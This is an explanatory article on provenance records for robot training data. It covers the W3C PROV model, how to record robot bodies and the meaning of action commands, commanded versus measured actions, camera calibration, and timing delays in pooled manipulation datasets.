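# Data provenance records for robot training: bodies, sensors, operators and coverage gaps

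## Robot demonstrations and what a provenance record is

Robot learning means training a model to control a robot from recorded experience, whereas in an older approach engineers write out the motions. Many recordings show robots attempting manipulation tasks, such as folding a shirt or putting a cup on a shelf, and laboratories pool them in large shared datasets. A provenance record is a structured description that accompanies such data. It covers where the data came from, who and what produced them, and what people and programs did to them afterwards.

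Language models could start from text that people had already written for other reasons. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that robotics has no comparable public stock of data. People therefore make most robot data on purpose, with a particular machine in a particular room, and someone present could have recorded nearly everything a later user would want to know. However, they may not have done so, or the notes may not have stayed with the files.

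### One mug, from the operator's hand to a trained policy

Suppose a laboratory wants a small robot arm to lift a mug off a table and set it on a shelf. An operator first does the task by teleoperation, controlling the robot through a device, in this case a second arm called the leader. The operator moves the leader by hand, and the working arm, the follower, copies it. In the open-source robot learning library described in *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026), a program reads the leader's joint positions and writes them to the follower. One reading in the paper's example has six numbers, including 84.74 for the turn of the shoulder, 70.6 for the elbow and 4.13 for the gripper.

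The program repeats this many times a second, saving an observation and an action at each time step. The observation is what the policy will later work from: camera images, the arm's joint positions and usually a written instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf". The action is the command that went to the arm. Fifteen seconds at 30 steps a second gives 450 such pairs. Together with the outcome, they make up one episode, a single recorded attempt at the task. The operator then puts the mug back and does it again. Cadene and colleagues say that as few as 50 episodes can be enough for ACT, a small model that handles one task at a time.

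Next, a script packs the episodes into training files. The LeRobot format stores joint positions and commands in tables and camera frames in video files. Many episodes share a file, so separate metadata marks where each episode begins and ends.

Training on these files is imitation learning: the model receives an observation, predicts an action, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to bring the prediction closer to the action in the recording. The result is a policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction, into robot actions. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, write out the objective for the usual form of this, behaviour cloning:

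$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,a_t)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at time step $t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to the recorded action. The formula has no term for whether the mug reached the shelf, which arm lifted it, or whether a person or an earlier policy controlled the robot. A fumbled grasp therefore counts as much as a clean one unless someone removes it from the dataset first.

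Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a model pretrained on images and text, take camera images and an instruction, and output actions. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses a mug example to distinguish running a policy from training one. While the robot works, each new image can change its next action, but the model's parameters change only during training on stored records. An error in those records can therefore enter the policy during training and remain in it wherever it is installed.

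### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called *PROV-DM* in 2013. The model has three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does. Activities use entities and generate new ones, and one entity can derive from another.

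For the mug, the chain looks like this:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated attempt | calibration file, instruction | raw recording | operator (on behalf of the laboratory), robot arm, recording program |
| Conversion and filtering | raw recordings | training file | engineer, conversion script |
| Training run | training file, pretrained model | policy | engineer, training program |
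| Autonomous attempt | policy, instruction | new raw recording | policy, robot arm, supervising person |

The last row lists the policy as both an entity and an agent. PROV permits this, which lets a user ask for the provenance of the agent itself. This matters once a laboratory trains its second policy partly on recordings of its first. The lineage of the data is the whole chain of processing steps, from raw recording to released dataset to trained model. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents a system for tracking lineage over repeated rounds of training. It treats any earlier policy that helped collect the new data as part of that data's description.

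An output is not necessarily derived from everything used in the activity that produced it. If an artist mixes some paint and never applies it, W3C would not normally count the painting as derived from that paint, even though the same activity used the paint and produced the painting. The same distinction applies to filtering robot data. Suppose a conversion script reads 200 mug episodes and removes 40 in which the mug fell. The script used all 200, but the training file derives from the remaining 160. A record that keeps only the derivations will omit the 40 removed episodes and any evidence that the mug fell.

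PROV seems to have been applied to robot data only very recently. Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, knew of no earlier study that had modelled the provenance of such data, thirteen years after the W3C standard came out. They modelled tests of a simulated mobile robot driving through indoor maps. Each test run is an activity, the robot is an agent and the files are entities. Loading the robot's configuration is a separate activity, which makes the settings used in each run explicit. Their 4,000 runs produced a graph of 307,127 linked statements, about 77 per run, which is clearly too many for an operator to record by hand.

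A valid provenance record can still be false. The documentation of prov, a software library for handling PROV data, describes provenance as somebody's account of what happened, so two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both are valid PROV. If the operator types the wrong arm into the form, the graph will be well formed but will name the wrong arm.

### Documents that a provenance record is not

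People already attach a lot of information to robot data, and some of it is easy to mistake for provenance. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the difference with a photograph, whose size is metadata but not provenance because it isn't information about how the picture was made.

A file format mostly records what a program needs to load data such as the mug episode correctly, rather than where the data came from. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* lists the metadata in its format: the names and shapes of the data fields, the frame rate, statistics for rescaling the numbers, and the positions where episodes start and end. The format also has a field for the type of robot, but Cadene and colleagues counted 2,370 shared datasets, containing 170,706 episodes, in which the type is "unknown". That is about one in seven of the about 16,000 datasets that people had shared in the format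 by September 2025, and all of them can still be used for training.

A quality score is a judgement about an episode, while provenance is information for making such judgements. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a release of 3,718 real-robot episodes, includes both. Its reward field is 1.0 at the end of every successful episode and 0 everywhere else, so 106 sloppy but not failed attempts get the same zero as 2,288 outright failures. Separate fields give the kind of controller, which is teleoperation for human demonstrations, and the exact version of the policy under test. Neither can be recovered from the reward. A good record would also include who or what assigned the score, and by which rule.

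A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, including its assumptions and intended use. Ortega and colleagues credit datasheets, model cards (the equivalent for trained models) and the metadata standard Croissant with making data easier to understand and reuse, but find that they do not by themselves supply formal provenance. A datasheet might well mention that five operators collected the mug data, but it would not normally link operator three to episode 112 and then to the policy trained on it.

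A provenance record is probably closest in content to a run-time event recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for such a recorder, modelled on an aircraft flight recorder. It stores time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions, along with the names of the manufacturer and a responsible person, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident or a near miss. But its capacity is fixed, and once full it overwrites its oldest entries. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives the typical span of an aircraft recorder as 17 to 25 hours, and that of a car recorder as little as 30 seconds. A provenance record has to last as long as anyone is using a model trained on the data, which could be years.

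Unlike the other records, provenance lets an engineer trace a fault to the policies trained on the affected data. Suppose an engineer notices on Friday that the wrist camera on the mug arm is a few degrees out, works out that someone knocked it on Tuesday, and needs to know which policies now in use learned from episodes recorded in between. The files load normally, and the scores are fine because the mug reached the shelf. The datasheet lists the right model of camera, and the event recorder may have overwritten Tuesday by now. With provenance, the engineer can go from the camera to the sessions that used it, then to their episodes, the dataset versions that include them, the training runs and finally the policies. According to *RoboLineage*, experts still reconstruct such links from scattered evidence and local practice. The RoboLineage system freezes the list of selected episodes before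 training starts and ties the finished policy to that list. The engineer would get a list of suspect policies, but would have to test them to find out whether any behaves worse.

### The same numbers on another body

Text needs provenance too, at least for copyright, but it remains more usable than robot actions when its context is lost. A sentence is still readable when nobody knows where it came from, and Potter notes that a chunk of existing text can serve as a training example unchanged, because the model sees part of it and predicts the rest.

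In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 22 kinds of robot and reduced every action to seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They did not align the coordinate frames, and they let the values stand for absolute positions, relative positions or velocities, depending on how each robot's original controller worked. The first number could be a position for one robot and a velocity for another, and they warn that the same action vector may produce very different motions. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, still describes actions as not directly comparable across datasets, and notes that padding them all to a common length makes their shape uniform without giving them a shared physical meaning.

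Recording a robot's model may not be enough, because two arms of the same model can respond differently to the same commands. Lee and colleagues recorded one motion on a Franka Research 3 arm and replayed the commands 50 times on a second arm of the same model. The position error was 32.6 mm, compared with 6.3 mm on the original. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations from the original arm to lift a box onto a desk succeeded in 98% of attempts on that arm and 18% on a new unit. With 50 attempts on each arm, the 80-point gap is far too large to be chance, but its exact size may not be typical because the test covered only one task and a couple of machines.

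Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) generalize from observations like these in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*. They are helping to draft ISO 26264-1, an international standard for humanoid robot datasets, so they have a stake in the conclusion. They argue that the meaningful unit of robot data is an embodied episode, which joins a body, a scene, a task, an execution and an outcome. If any one of these is missing, the others become hard to interpret. A joint trajectory depends on the arm's shape and how its controller works. A force reading means little without a record of which objects were in contact. As Gao and colleagues stress, a gripper's closure alone does not confirm that it is holding anything, and a missed grasp could come from an outdated position estimate, a badly chosen grip or late execution.

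Liu and colleagues argue that even a million trajectories could not support reliable reuse across robots without descriptions of the bodies. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill and colleagues improved the performance of several robots by training on coarsely aligned data. But they still had to know which data came from which robot, because they rescaled each dataset's actions separately and converted the model's output back according to the robot in use. This probably means that a model can learn something useful from data on poorly described bodies, but that a person looking at the data afterwards cannot tell what it learned from which body, or where to expect it to fail. That limitation is the main problem for a safety assessment.

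### What to record, and at what level

For robot training data, then, a provenance record should let a reader find out four things:

- Which body produced the data. This is the embodiment: the robot's structure, joints, end effector (the gripper or hand), controller and action commands.
- Which sensors were present, where they sat, and how people had calibrated and synchronised them. A mug behind the arm is invisible to a camera on the wrong side, however good the demonstration.
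- Who or what was in control at a given moment: a person, a script, a policy or some mixture.
- What is missing. Perhaps the mug was always empty, nobody ever reached across the table, and the operator deleted the attempts that failed.

Coverage gaps differ in kind from the other items in the record because sensors don't log what is missing from the data. To find the gaps, someone has to declare the range of bodies, tasks, places and conditions that the data should cover, then compare the data with that range.

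The facts in a provenance record change at different rates, so a single form for the whole dataset is not enough. A person can take over from the policy in the middle of an episode, so the record has to show who or what is in control at each time step. The instruction, outcome and policy version can be recorded once per episode. *Rollout then Recycle* also stores the controller type once per episode, which works well as long as the controller stays the same throughout. If a person takes over partway through, that label is wrong for part of the episode.

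A session is a useful level between the episode and the dataset. It is a stretch of collection during which the arm, the cameras and their calibration stay the same, so the laboratory can enter those details once and let every episode in the session point to them. When someone knocks the camera, a new session begins. Ortega and colleagues used a similar arrangement for their tests, with separate levels for the campaign, the configuration and the single run, because the same configuration can recur on other dates and with other software versions. The filtering rules, the version history and the declared gaps belong at the dataset level. For example, if 40 episodes are filtered out because the mug was dropped, nothing in the remaining 160 shows that they were removed.

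## Recording the robot's body and what its action commands mean

The embodiment part of a provenance record identifies the machine and defines the numbers that people or programs sent to it. A reader needs both to turn a row of an action file back into a physical motion. For the mug arm, the laboratory would fill in these fields once per session, and start a new session whenever one of them changed:

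| Field | What to enter | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, model, serial number | The individual arm, with dates of repairs | Telling apart two arms of the same model |
| Kinematic description file | The exact version of the file that lists links, joints and joint zero positions | Working out where the gripper was from the joint angles |
| End effector | Gripper or hand, and the offset from its mounting plate to the fingertips | Knowing which point the recorded positions refer to |
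| Payload | Mass of the tool and of what it carries | Judging how far a command really moved the arm |
| Firmware and controller | Versions, controller type and gains | Relating commands to motion and force |
| Limits | Maximum speed, force and step size, including limits set in software | Knowing whether the arm could carry out a command in full |
| Control rate | How often commands went out | Turning steps into speeds |
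| Each action number | Frame, units, absolute or relative, and whether commanded, measured or inferred | Reading the action at all |

A name such as "Franka Research 3" fills in only part of the first row. Lee and colleagues, who found that a policy could fail on a second arm of the same model, also tested that policy on a single arm under changed conditions. The policy, their baseline, had learned to output control commands and could lift a 90 g box almost every time. When metal pieces brought the box to 530 g, the gripper took hold but the arm never lifted it. Multiplying the controller's proportional gain by 1.5 also reduced success to zero, because the arm overshot the box, and halving the gain reduced it to 25%. Sending commands at 30 Hz instead of 15 Hz caused a 48% drop in success. They made these changes after training, but training data is affected in the same way, because a command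 recorded under one load or gain produces a different motion under another.

The gains are the least obvious field. They set how hard the motors push when a joint is away from its target. For a simple position controller, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, give the command that produces a wanted torque as

$$q_{\text{des}} = q + K_p^{-1}\left(\tau + K_d\,\dot{q}\right)$$

where $q$ is the joint's actual position, $\dot{q}$ its speed, $\tau$ the torque, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ the stiffness and damping gains. Take a joint that is standing still and needs 10 newton-metres. If $K_p$ is 100 newton-metres per radian, the command must lie 0.1 radians beyond the joint's actual position. If $K_p$ is 1,000, it must lie only 0.01 radians beyond. The motion is the same and the action label is different.

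Bronars and colleagues used this relation to rewrite simulated demonstrations for many gain settings, and behaviour cloning worked best with soft, heavily damped ones. They rarely found exact gain values in DROID, a large public dataset of Franka demonstrations from many laboratories, or in the several Open X-Embodiment datasets they examined. They could only compare commands with measured positions, which matched so closely that the controllers were probably stiff.

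Software limits can be just as hard to find later. *SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) drove a Franka arm through a program that updated each joint's target 30 times a second and capped each change at 0.005 radians. The target could therefore move at most 0.15 radians a second, a limit that isn't in the manufacturer's data sheet.

### One action, several motions

Suppose a row of the mug dataset begins with (0.02, 0, 0), in metres, as a displacement of the gripper. If the frame is the robot's base, with x pointing forward, y left and z up, the gripper should move 2 cm forward. Now suppose that the numbers refer to the tool's own frame, and that the tool has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise about the vertical. In base coordinates the motion becomes

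$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.02\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.02\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

which is 2 cm to the left. A gripper that should have approached the mug would slide past it, or knock it over.

If an action value of 0.02 is a displacement in metres per step, the gripper moves at 0.2 m/s at 10 Hz and 0.1 m/s at 5 Hz. If it is a velocity in metres per second, the gripper moves at 0.02 m/s at either rate. If it is an absolute position, the gripper moves to a point 2 cm in front of the base's origin, which is inside the robot on most arms. Field names don't reliably show which meaning applies. According to Lee and colleagues, the DROID command called "Cartesian velocity" is a displacement rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so 0.02 there would presumably be 2% of the largest step.

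A reader also has to know which point on the robot the recorded pose describes. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (Xie, Meng and colleagues, 2025) points out that datasets often give the pose of the flange, the plate where the tool bolts on, although the point that matters for grasping is between the fingertips. If the fingertips are 15 cm from the flange and the wrist tilts by 30 degrees, the fingertips move almost 8 cm while the flange's position doesn't change.

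Teams that pool datasets spend a lot of effort recovering these conventions. The checklist in *Phoenix* (2026) covers position units, rotation conventions, both reference frames, which arm is left and which is right, which direction opens the gripper, and whether commands are absolute or incremental. For *RoboJEPA* (2026), engineers converted one source from degrees to radians and shifted the wrist joint in another by 90 degrees so that its zero position matched the kinematic file. Each correction is easy once someone knows it is needed, and the original laboratory could have written down the convention in a minute.

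### Commanded, measured and inferred actions

Even when units and frames are settled, a column headed "action" can hold different kinds of quantity. A commanded action is what the controller received. Measured motion is what the sensors recorded the robot doing. An inferred action is a later estimate, perhaps made from video. Gao and colleagues insist that records keep these distinguishable. A separate paper, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), sets out a record structure with one field for the command and another for the measured response, and calls for markers on missing measurements and provenance for inferred values. Pooled data often mix these kinds of action. The training data for *PDRVLA* (2026), for example, used a dataset's target pose as the action where there was one, and the next observed pose otherwise.

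Whether a policy is trained on commanded or measured actions can decide whether it works. In *Beyond State-as-Action*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained the same VLA twice on the same teleoperated demonstrations, first with the recorded arm commands as labels and then with the joint positions the arms reached. The robot fully inserted a cable in 60.0% of 35 attempts when trained on commands, against 25.7% when trained on measured positions. It mated two connectors in 33.3% of 30 attempts with commands and 0% with measured positions. Both versions handed over a soft package in 80.0% of attempts.

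Both cable policies lined up the plug in 77.1% of attempts, but the one trained on measured positions tended to leave it half inserted. Li and colleagues suggest that friction nearly stops the plug while the operator keeps pushing, so the measured positions show an arm almost at rest. They call this explanation plausible, but their success counts don't establish the mechanism.

Measured motion transfers better between robots than commands do. Lee and colleagues trained policies on 250 demonstrations from a UR5 arm and ran them on a Franka, an arm of a different make. The policy trained on the UR5's commands never succeeded in sweeping a cloth across the table. The policy trained on measured displacements succeeded in 92% of attempts, using a small converter that turned each displacement into a command for the Franka. But Lee and colleagues concede that displacement may not reflect force,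 which the plug task depended on. So it seems best to keep both commands and measured motion, as Li and colleagues recommend, along with their time alignment and any relabelling.

The distinction between commanded and measured positions matters even more for claims about speed or force than for training. Suppose the gripper presses the mug against the shelf, and the operator's command lies 2 cm inside the shelf. An impedance controller acts roughly like a spring between the commanded and actual positions, so with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre it pushes with 500 × 0.02 = 10 newtons. Someone with only the commands would report 2 cm of travel that never happened, and someone with only the measured positions would report no motion and miss the push. With both, plus the stiffness, a reader can estimate the force, though a force sensor would be better. The same issue arises with grippers,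 where the survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes a measured force and torque from a commanded gripper setting.

Later editing can also make a speed estimate inaccurate. Lin and colleagues removed nearly motionless frames from their own demonstrations and labeled each remaining frame with the measured position from the next one. They then exported the video at a constant 30 frames per second. An average speed calculated from that video would be too high because the pauses are missing. They kept the original timestamps, so the error is avoidable in their case.

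### Bodies that are hard to name

An arm used with two different grippers should have two embodiment entries that share the arm's details. *PDRVLA* reports that hardware names vary across datasets and that the same arm can carry different grippers or a dexterous hand. An entry with only the arm's name would therefore merge bodies that grasp differently. The fingertip offset, the payload and the meaning of the last action number can all change with the gripper.

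A worn or repaired arm keeps its serial number but may respond differently than before. The two Frankas that Lee and colleagues compared dated from 2022 and 2024, and ran the same controller with the same gravity settings. The difference in their responses could come from wear, manufacturing or something as minor as cable tension, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Laboratories can account for such changes by opening a new entry after a repair and measuring the arm's response. To fit their converter, Lee and colleagues had the arm make 10 short random movements, which took about a minute, and recorded its commands and its actual movements. Saving such a run at the start of every session would show later readers how the arm behaved that day, even if nobody had logged the gains.

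Other sources leave some of the fields with nothing to put in them:

| Source | What moved | Commanded | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | The robot | Robot commands | Robot motion | Usually nothing |
| Handheld gripper | A person holding a tool | Nothing | Tool motion | Robot joint motion |
| Human video | A person | Nothing | Images | Hand motion, then robot actions |
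| Simulation | A modelled robot | Commands to the simulator | Simulated motion | How a real robot would respond |
| Video model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The images and the actions |

With a handheld gripper, a person does the task while the tool records its own path, so the robot field should read "none". If someone later calculates joint angles for a particular arm, the lineage should list that arm as the conversion target. Handheld data can be very useful. *In-Context Learning for Robots* lists YUBI, a collection of 8,434 hours over 119 tasks, whose makers use the same gripper on different robot arms. Lee and colleagues combined 550 handheld recordings with 10 robot demonstrations, and did 50% better when both datasets expressed actions as measured displacement than when the robot data used commands. But a handheld recording can't show whether a robot arm could reach the same poses,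 or how fast.

Human video has no tool measurements either. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that it contains no robot commands and can't fully determine the forces involved. Software has to reconstruct the hand and map it onto a robot. Hidden fingers, ambiguous depth and camera-tracking errors can distort the reconstructed path, and the distortion passes into the action labels.

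*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes a program that turns a human video into a video of a robot doing the same thing, and a second model that infers joint actions from the images. A further step corrects the wrist using the reconstructed hand, so the wrist and finger values in a single action come from different sources. The robot "states" are the inferred actions shifted by a fixed delay, so they will always agree with the actions, and that agreement is no evidence that a robot could do the task.

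Simulated episodes include commands and responses, but the robot's body is a file and a set of physics settings, so the record needs the simulator's version, the robot model, and parameters such as friction and motor delay. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment with humanoid arms and hands in which researchers tuned simulated robots to match less than four minutes of real motion. Eight of ten policies trained on the best-matching simulated robot could perform a real grasp, while none of those trained on the worst-matching one could. Simulators may also simplify contact physics. In one household simulator, dirt disappears as soon as the right tool touches it, so a successful wipe there shows little about scrubbing force.

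A record should also state whether the actions were executed, either on a robot or in simulation. MimicGen, a program that adapts demonstrations to new object positions, runs each adapted motion in simulation and stores only successful runs. DemoGen adapts the motion and the 3D images by calculation alone. Data from video models is the furthest removed from execution. With DreamGen, developers generate video of a robot, infer actions from it and judge the data by how well a policy trained on it performs. Gao and colleagues report that a humanoid learned 22 new behaviours this way from teleoperation data for a single task, but they point out that this result doesn't validate individual trajectories. An entry for such an episode should name the video model and the model that inferred the actions, and state that no robot executed them.

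### What the SCAP audit could and could not check

How much of this can someone recover after the data have been pooled? Lin and colleagues give unusually detailed figures. They audited 14,676 hours of real and synthetic robot data for possible use in training and kept 9,843, about two-thirds. Their checks looked for six faults:

- no end-effector data anywhere in a trajectory
- data for only one arm of a two-armed robot
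- a recorded gripper pose too far from the pose computed from the joint angles
- abrupt jumps in states or actions
- states and actions that followed different trends, even allowing for delay
- extreme or invalid numbers

Lin and colleagues removed 2,421 hours that lacked end-effector data and another 2,001 hours that they could not validate. Together, these account for about nine-tenths of everything they dropped. These exclusions had little to do with how well the robots performed, and some of the discarded experience may be good. For sources that held only joint readings, *RoboJEPA* computed the gripper poses from a kinematic model of the arm. This requires knowing which arm was used and where its joint zeros lie.

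The 9,843 hours that passed still use different coordinate frames, because Lin and colleagues preserved each source's own. About 70% of the hours use a frame fixed to the robot's base or torso, 23% use the head camera's frame, and for 282 hours they could not resolve the frame or reference point. Two releases of the AgiBot World dataset use different frames and different reference points on the arm. For some data from another source, RoboMIND, the checks covered position but not the full orientation convention. They also kept 81 hours from a simulated benchmark without unified end-effector data. A trajectory in an unknown frame can be complete, smooth and free of invalid numbers, so passing most of these checks wouldn't show which way (0.02, 0, 0) points.

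The share of data that an audit rejects is a poor measure of data quality. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* converted 10,208 hours from six families of datasets and marked only 135 hours, or 1.3%, for exclusion, but it had started from selected subsets and masked individual frames. Lin and colleagues kept nothing from 936 hours of Open X-Embodiment data in LeRobot format, while Xie and colleagues used twelve datasets from the same collection. The method Xie and colleagues used needs only video and joint angles to estimate the camera's position, plus a model of the arm and gripper to convert the actions. People stepped in where the software failed.

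### Can a large model absorb the differences?

If a large enough network can infer which convention applies, much of this record-keeping might be unnecessary for training. The idea has had serious support since 2023, when O'Neill and colleagues trained models on data from nine of the 22 embodiments in Open X-Embodiment. Where a robot had little data, a small model, RT-1-X, had a 50% higher mean success rate than models trained on that robot's data alone. Where a robot had plenty, RT-1-X did worse than the same network trained only on that robot, succeeding 73% of the time against 92% in one case. The much larger RT-2-X reached 91% in that case.

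The best evidence that skills transferred between robot bodies comes from leaving one robot's dataset out of training. On tasks that appeared only in another robot's data, RT-2-X succeeded 75.8% of the time, but 42.8% when O'Neill and colleagues left out that robot's dataset. They gave no criterion for predicting when such transfer will happen.

Newer results also generally favour pooling. In *EgoX* (2026), pretraining on humans and several robots raised average task progress from 0.63 to 0.80 across 13 combinations of task and robot. The full mixture included the target robot doing other tasks, so some of the gain may have come from that robot's own data rather than from other bodies. On a real two-armed robot, Xie and colleagues got 51.3% success after pretraining on unaligned data and 35.0% with no pretraining.

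Xie and colleagues' simulation results are often cited as evidence that unaligned pretraining does harm. Unaligned pretraining ended at 36.1%, below the 42.4% of a model trained from scratch, which they call negative transfer. But unaligned pretraining was ahead at all five earlier checkpoints, and the scratch model jumped by 11 points between the last two, so the case for harm rests on one noisy comparison. The benefit of alignment is better supported. Expressing every action in the camera's frame gave 48.0% in simulation and 77.5% on the real robot. Putting the robot's name in the instruction helped much less, with a best score of 39.4% in simulation, perhaps because a model can't infer from a name what the action values mean.

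Some mixtures lower performance. In *EWAM* (2026), replacing 30 of 90 robot episodes with human ones cut success from 70% to 40%, and pretraining on human data brought it back to 60%. Part of that loss could come from having fewer robot episodes. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports that pooling across bodies did no harm with expert data and was most likely to do harm when most trajectories were poor and the bodies were diverse.

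The strongest evidence against the objection involves differences between arms that a camera can't show. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained VLA on 6,614 DROID episodes, all from the same model of arm but from many individual units. On two tasks with a marker and a cup, the version trained on measured displacement beat the version trained on commands by 80 and 84 percentage points. Their converter also adjusts itself while the robot moves, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, despite its size and pretraining, the command-based policy clearly hadn't learned to handle the individual arm it was controlling.

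A large model can probably handle considerable variety among robots that look different, especially if it later trains on the target robot. It has much less information to work with when two arms look identical but respond differently to the same command. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) leaves open which facts about a body developers should supply and which a model can infer through interaction. Researchers can test whether a model needs a particular fact by withholding that field, but only if the laboratory recorded it.

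## Recording sensors, calibration and timing

With the embodiment entry, a reader can turn a recorded action into a motion. Reading the observations takes a second entry, the sensing configuration, which describes the sensors and what software later did to their output. Suppose the mug arm has one camera on a tripod to the left of the table, another on its wrist, and an encoder in each joint. The laboratory could enter most of these fields once per session, but would have to log dropped frames for each episode:

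| Field | What to enter | Can someone recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor identity | Maker, model, serial number, and a name that describes the view | The view, by looking; the serial number, no |
| Mounting | Position, direction, and what the sensor is attached to | Often, if the arm is in view |
| Field of view, resolution, rate | Values at capture, before any resizing | Roughly |
| Intrinsic calibration | Values, date and error | Roughly |
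| Extrinsic calibration | Values, date and error | For many episodes |
| Clock and synchronisation | Which clock stamps each stream, and how the clocks stay in step | Rarely |
| Latency | Delay between an event and its timestamp, for each sensor | Sometimes, if it was constant |
| Dropped frames | How many, and when | Not after resampling |
| Later processing | Compression, cropping, masking, resampling, streams removed | The steps, sometimes; the lost content, no |

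### Calibration

Calibration relates a sensor's numbers to physical quantities. A camera needs two kinds. Intrinsic calibration describes the camera itself, mainly its focal length in pixels, the pixel at the centre of its view and the distortion of its lens. Extrinsic calibration gives the camera's position and orientation relative to something else, usually the robot's base for a tripod camera and the gripper for a wrist camera. If we ignore lens distortion, a point $p$ in the robot's coordinates appears at horizontal pixel

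$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c, \qquad (X, Y, Z)^{\top} = R\,p + T$$

where the rotation $R$ and translation $T$ are the extrinsics, $f$ is the focal length, $c$ is the central pixel, $X$ is how far the point lies to the right of the camera's axis and $Z$ is its distance along that axis.

In an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, with $f = 600$ and $c = 320$, a mug 1 m away and 10 cm to the right appears at pixel 380. A script then crops the image to its central square and shrinks it to 224 × 224, the frame size used by *FELT* (2026), a project on predicting touch signals from video. The mug is now at pixel 140, and software that still uses the original intrinsics will place it 30 cm to the left. The correct values for the new image are $f = 280$ and $c = 112$. Calculating them requires both the original values and the details of the crop and resize.

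Extrinsics go wrong more easily, because knocking the tripod is enough to change them. Turning the camera 3 degrees shifts the apparent position of a mug 1 m away by about 5 cm, enough to miss the handle. The usual error measure is reprojection error, the average distance in pixels between where the calibration predicts that known points will appear and where they do appear. It needs a date beside it, because an error measured before the camera was knocked doesn't show whether the calibration is still accurate.

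DROID, the large public Franka dataset, includes camera extrinsics, but users have found many of them to be wrong. *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) reports a substantial number of samples in which the calculated gripper position doesn't match the gripper in the image. *Cloak* (2026) found the wrist-camera extrinsics too noisy for pixel-level work. *CtRNet-X* (2024) took ten random episodes and compared the robot's outline in the image with the outline predicted from the supplied extrinsics. The overlap was 0.0186, where 1 is perfect, and re-estimating the extrinsics raised it to 0.8356. An overlap that close to zero could result from a mismatch between the pose conventions used by the dataset and the test, as well as from bad calibration.

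*Checkerboard No More* (2026) reports a better result for DROID, whose calibrations differed from a later recalculation by a median of 1.4 cm and 1.6 degrees over 47 camera views. But the selection favoured views where DROID's calibration already agreed with measured depth, so users should probably expect centimetre-level error from the well-calibrated part of the dataset.

### Clocks, delays and dropped frames

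A timestamp is hard to use unless the reader knows which clock produced it and which event it marks. In *Realtime-VLA V2*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the delays in one setup with a lightweight arm and an off-the-shelf camera. The camera exposed each image 55 ms before its timestamp, and the image reached the program 33 ms after the timestamp. Joint readings were 50 ms old, and the arm's motion trailed its commands by 150 ms.

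Researchers measured the camera delay by filming a strip of LEDs driven by the system clock and comparing the time shown by the lights with the image's timestamp. To measure the arm's delays, they made it sway in front of a screen that displayed the current time, the reported position and the commanded position as moving bars, and filmed the arm and screen with a fast camera. This method was accurate to within about 5 ms. Many phones can film fast enough, so most laboratories could repeat the test.

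Delays vary a lot between setups. *FELT* used a QR code to measure a 315 ms delay for a GoPro camera connected by HDMI, and subtracted it from the image timestamps. *Pixel* (2026), a mobile robot system, stores a source time and a reception time for every sample, so a reader can see how long delivery took. It also synchronises its computers' clocks using a program called chrony. According to Liu and colleagues, synchronisation with the Precision Time Protocol can reduce variation between machines to around 100 microseconds. Synchronised clocks won't remove a camera's exposure delay, though, so an image's timestamp can still be 55 ms late.

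Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on mobile robots that found a much larger effect. When software estimates a robot's path by combining a camera with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, a 40 ms offset between the two can produce up to 10 m of position error and 3 degrees of rotation error. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers only 4 cm in 40 ms, so most of the 10 m must have accumulated along the way. A bolted-down arm gets its position from joint encoders and wouldn't drift like this.

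In their other example, which applies directly to an arm near people, 100 ms of timing uncertainty at a closing speed of 2 m/s corresponds to 0.2 m of separation. Suppose a person walks towards the mug arm at 1.5 m/s while the gripper moves towards them at 0.5 m/s. A frame labelled 12.0 seconds shows a gap of 0.5 m, and the control log has a stop command at the same time. If the camera took the frame up to 100 ms before its label, the gap at the moment of the command was between 0.3 and 0.5 m. A laboratory that counts anything under 0.4 m as a near miss can't classify this event. The gap would also have kept shrinking while the arm came to rest.

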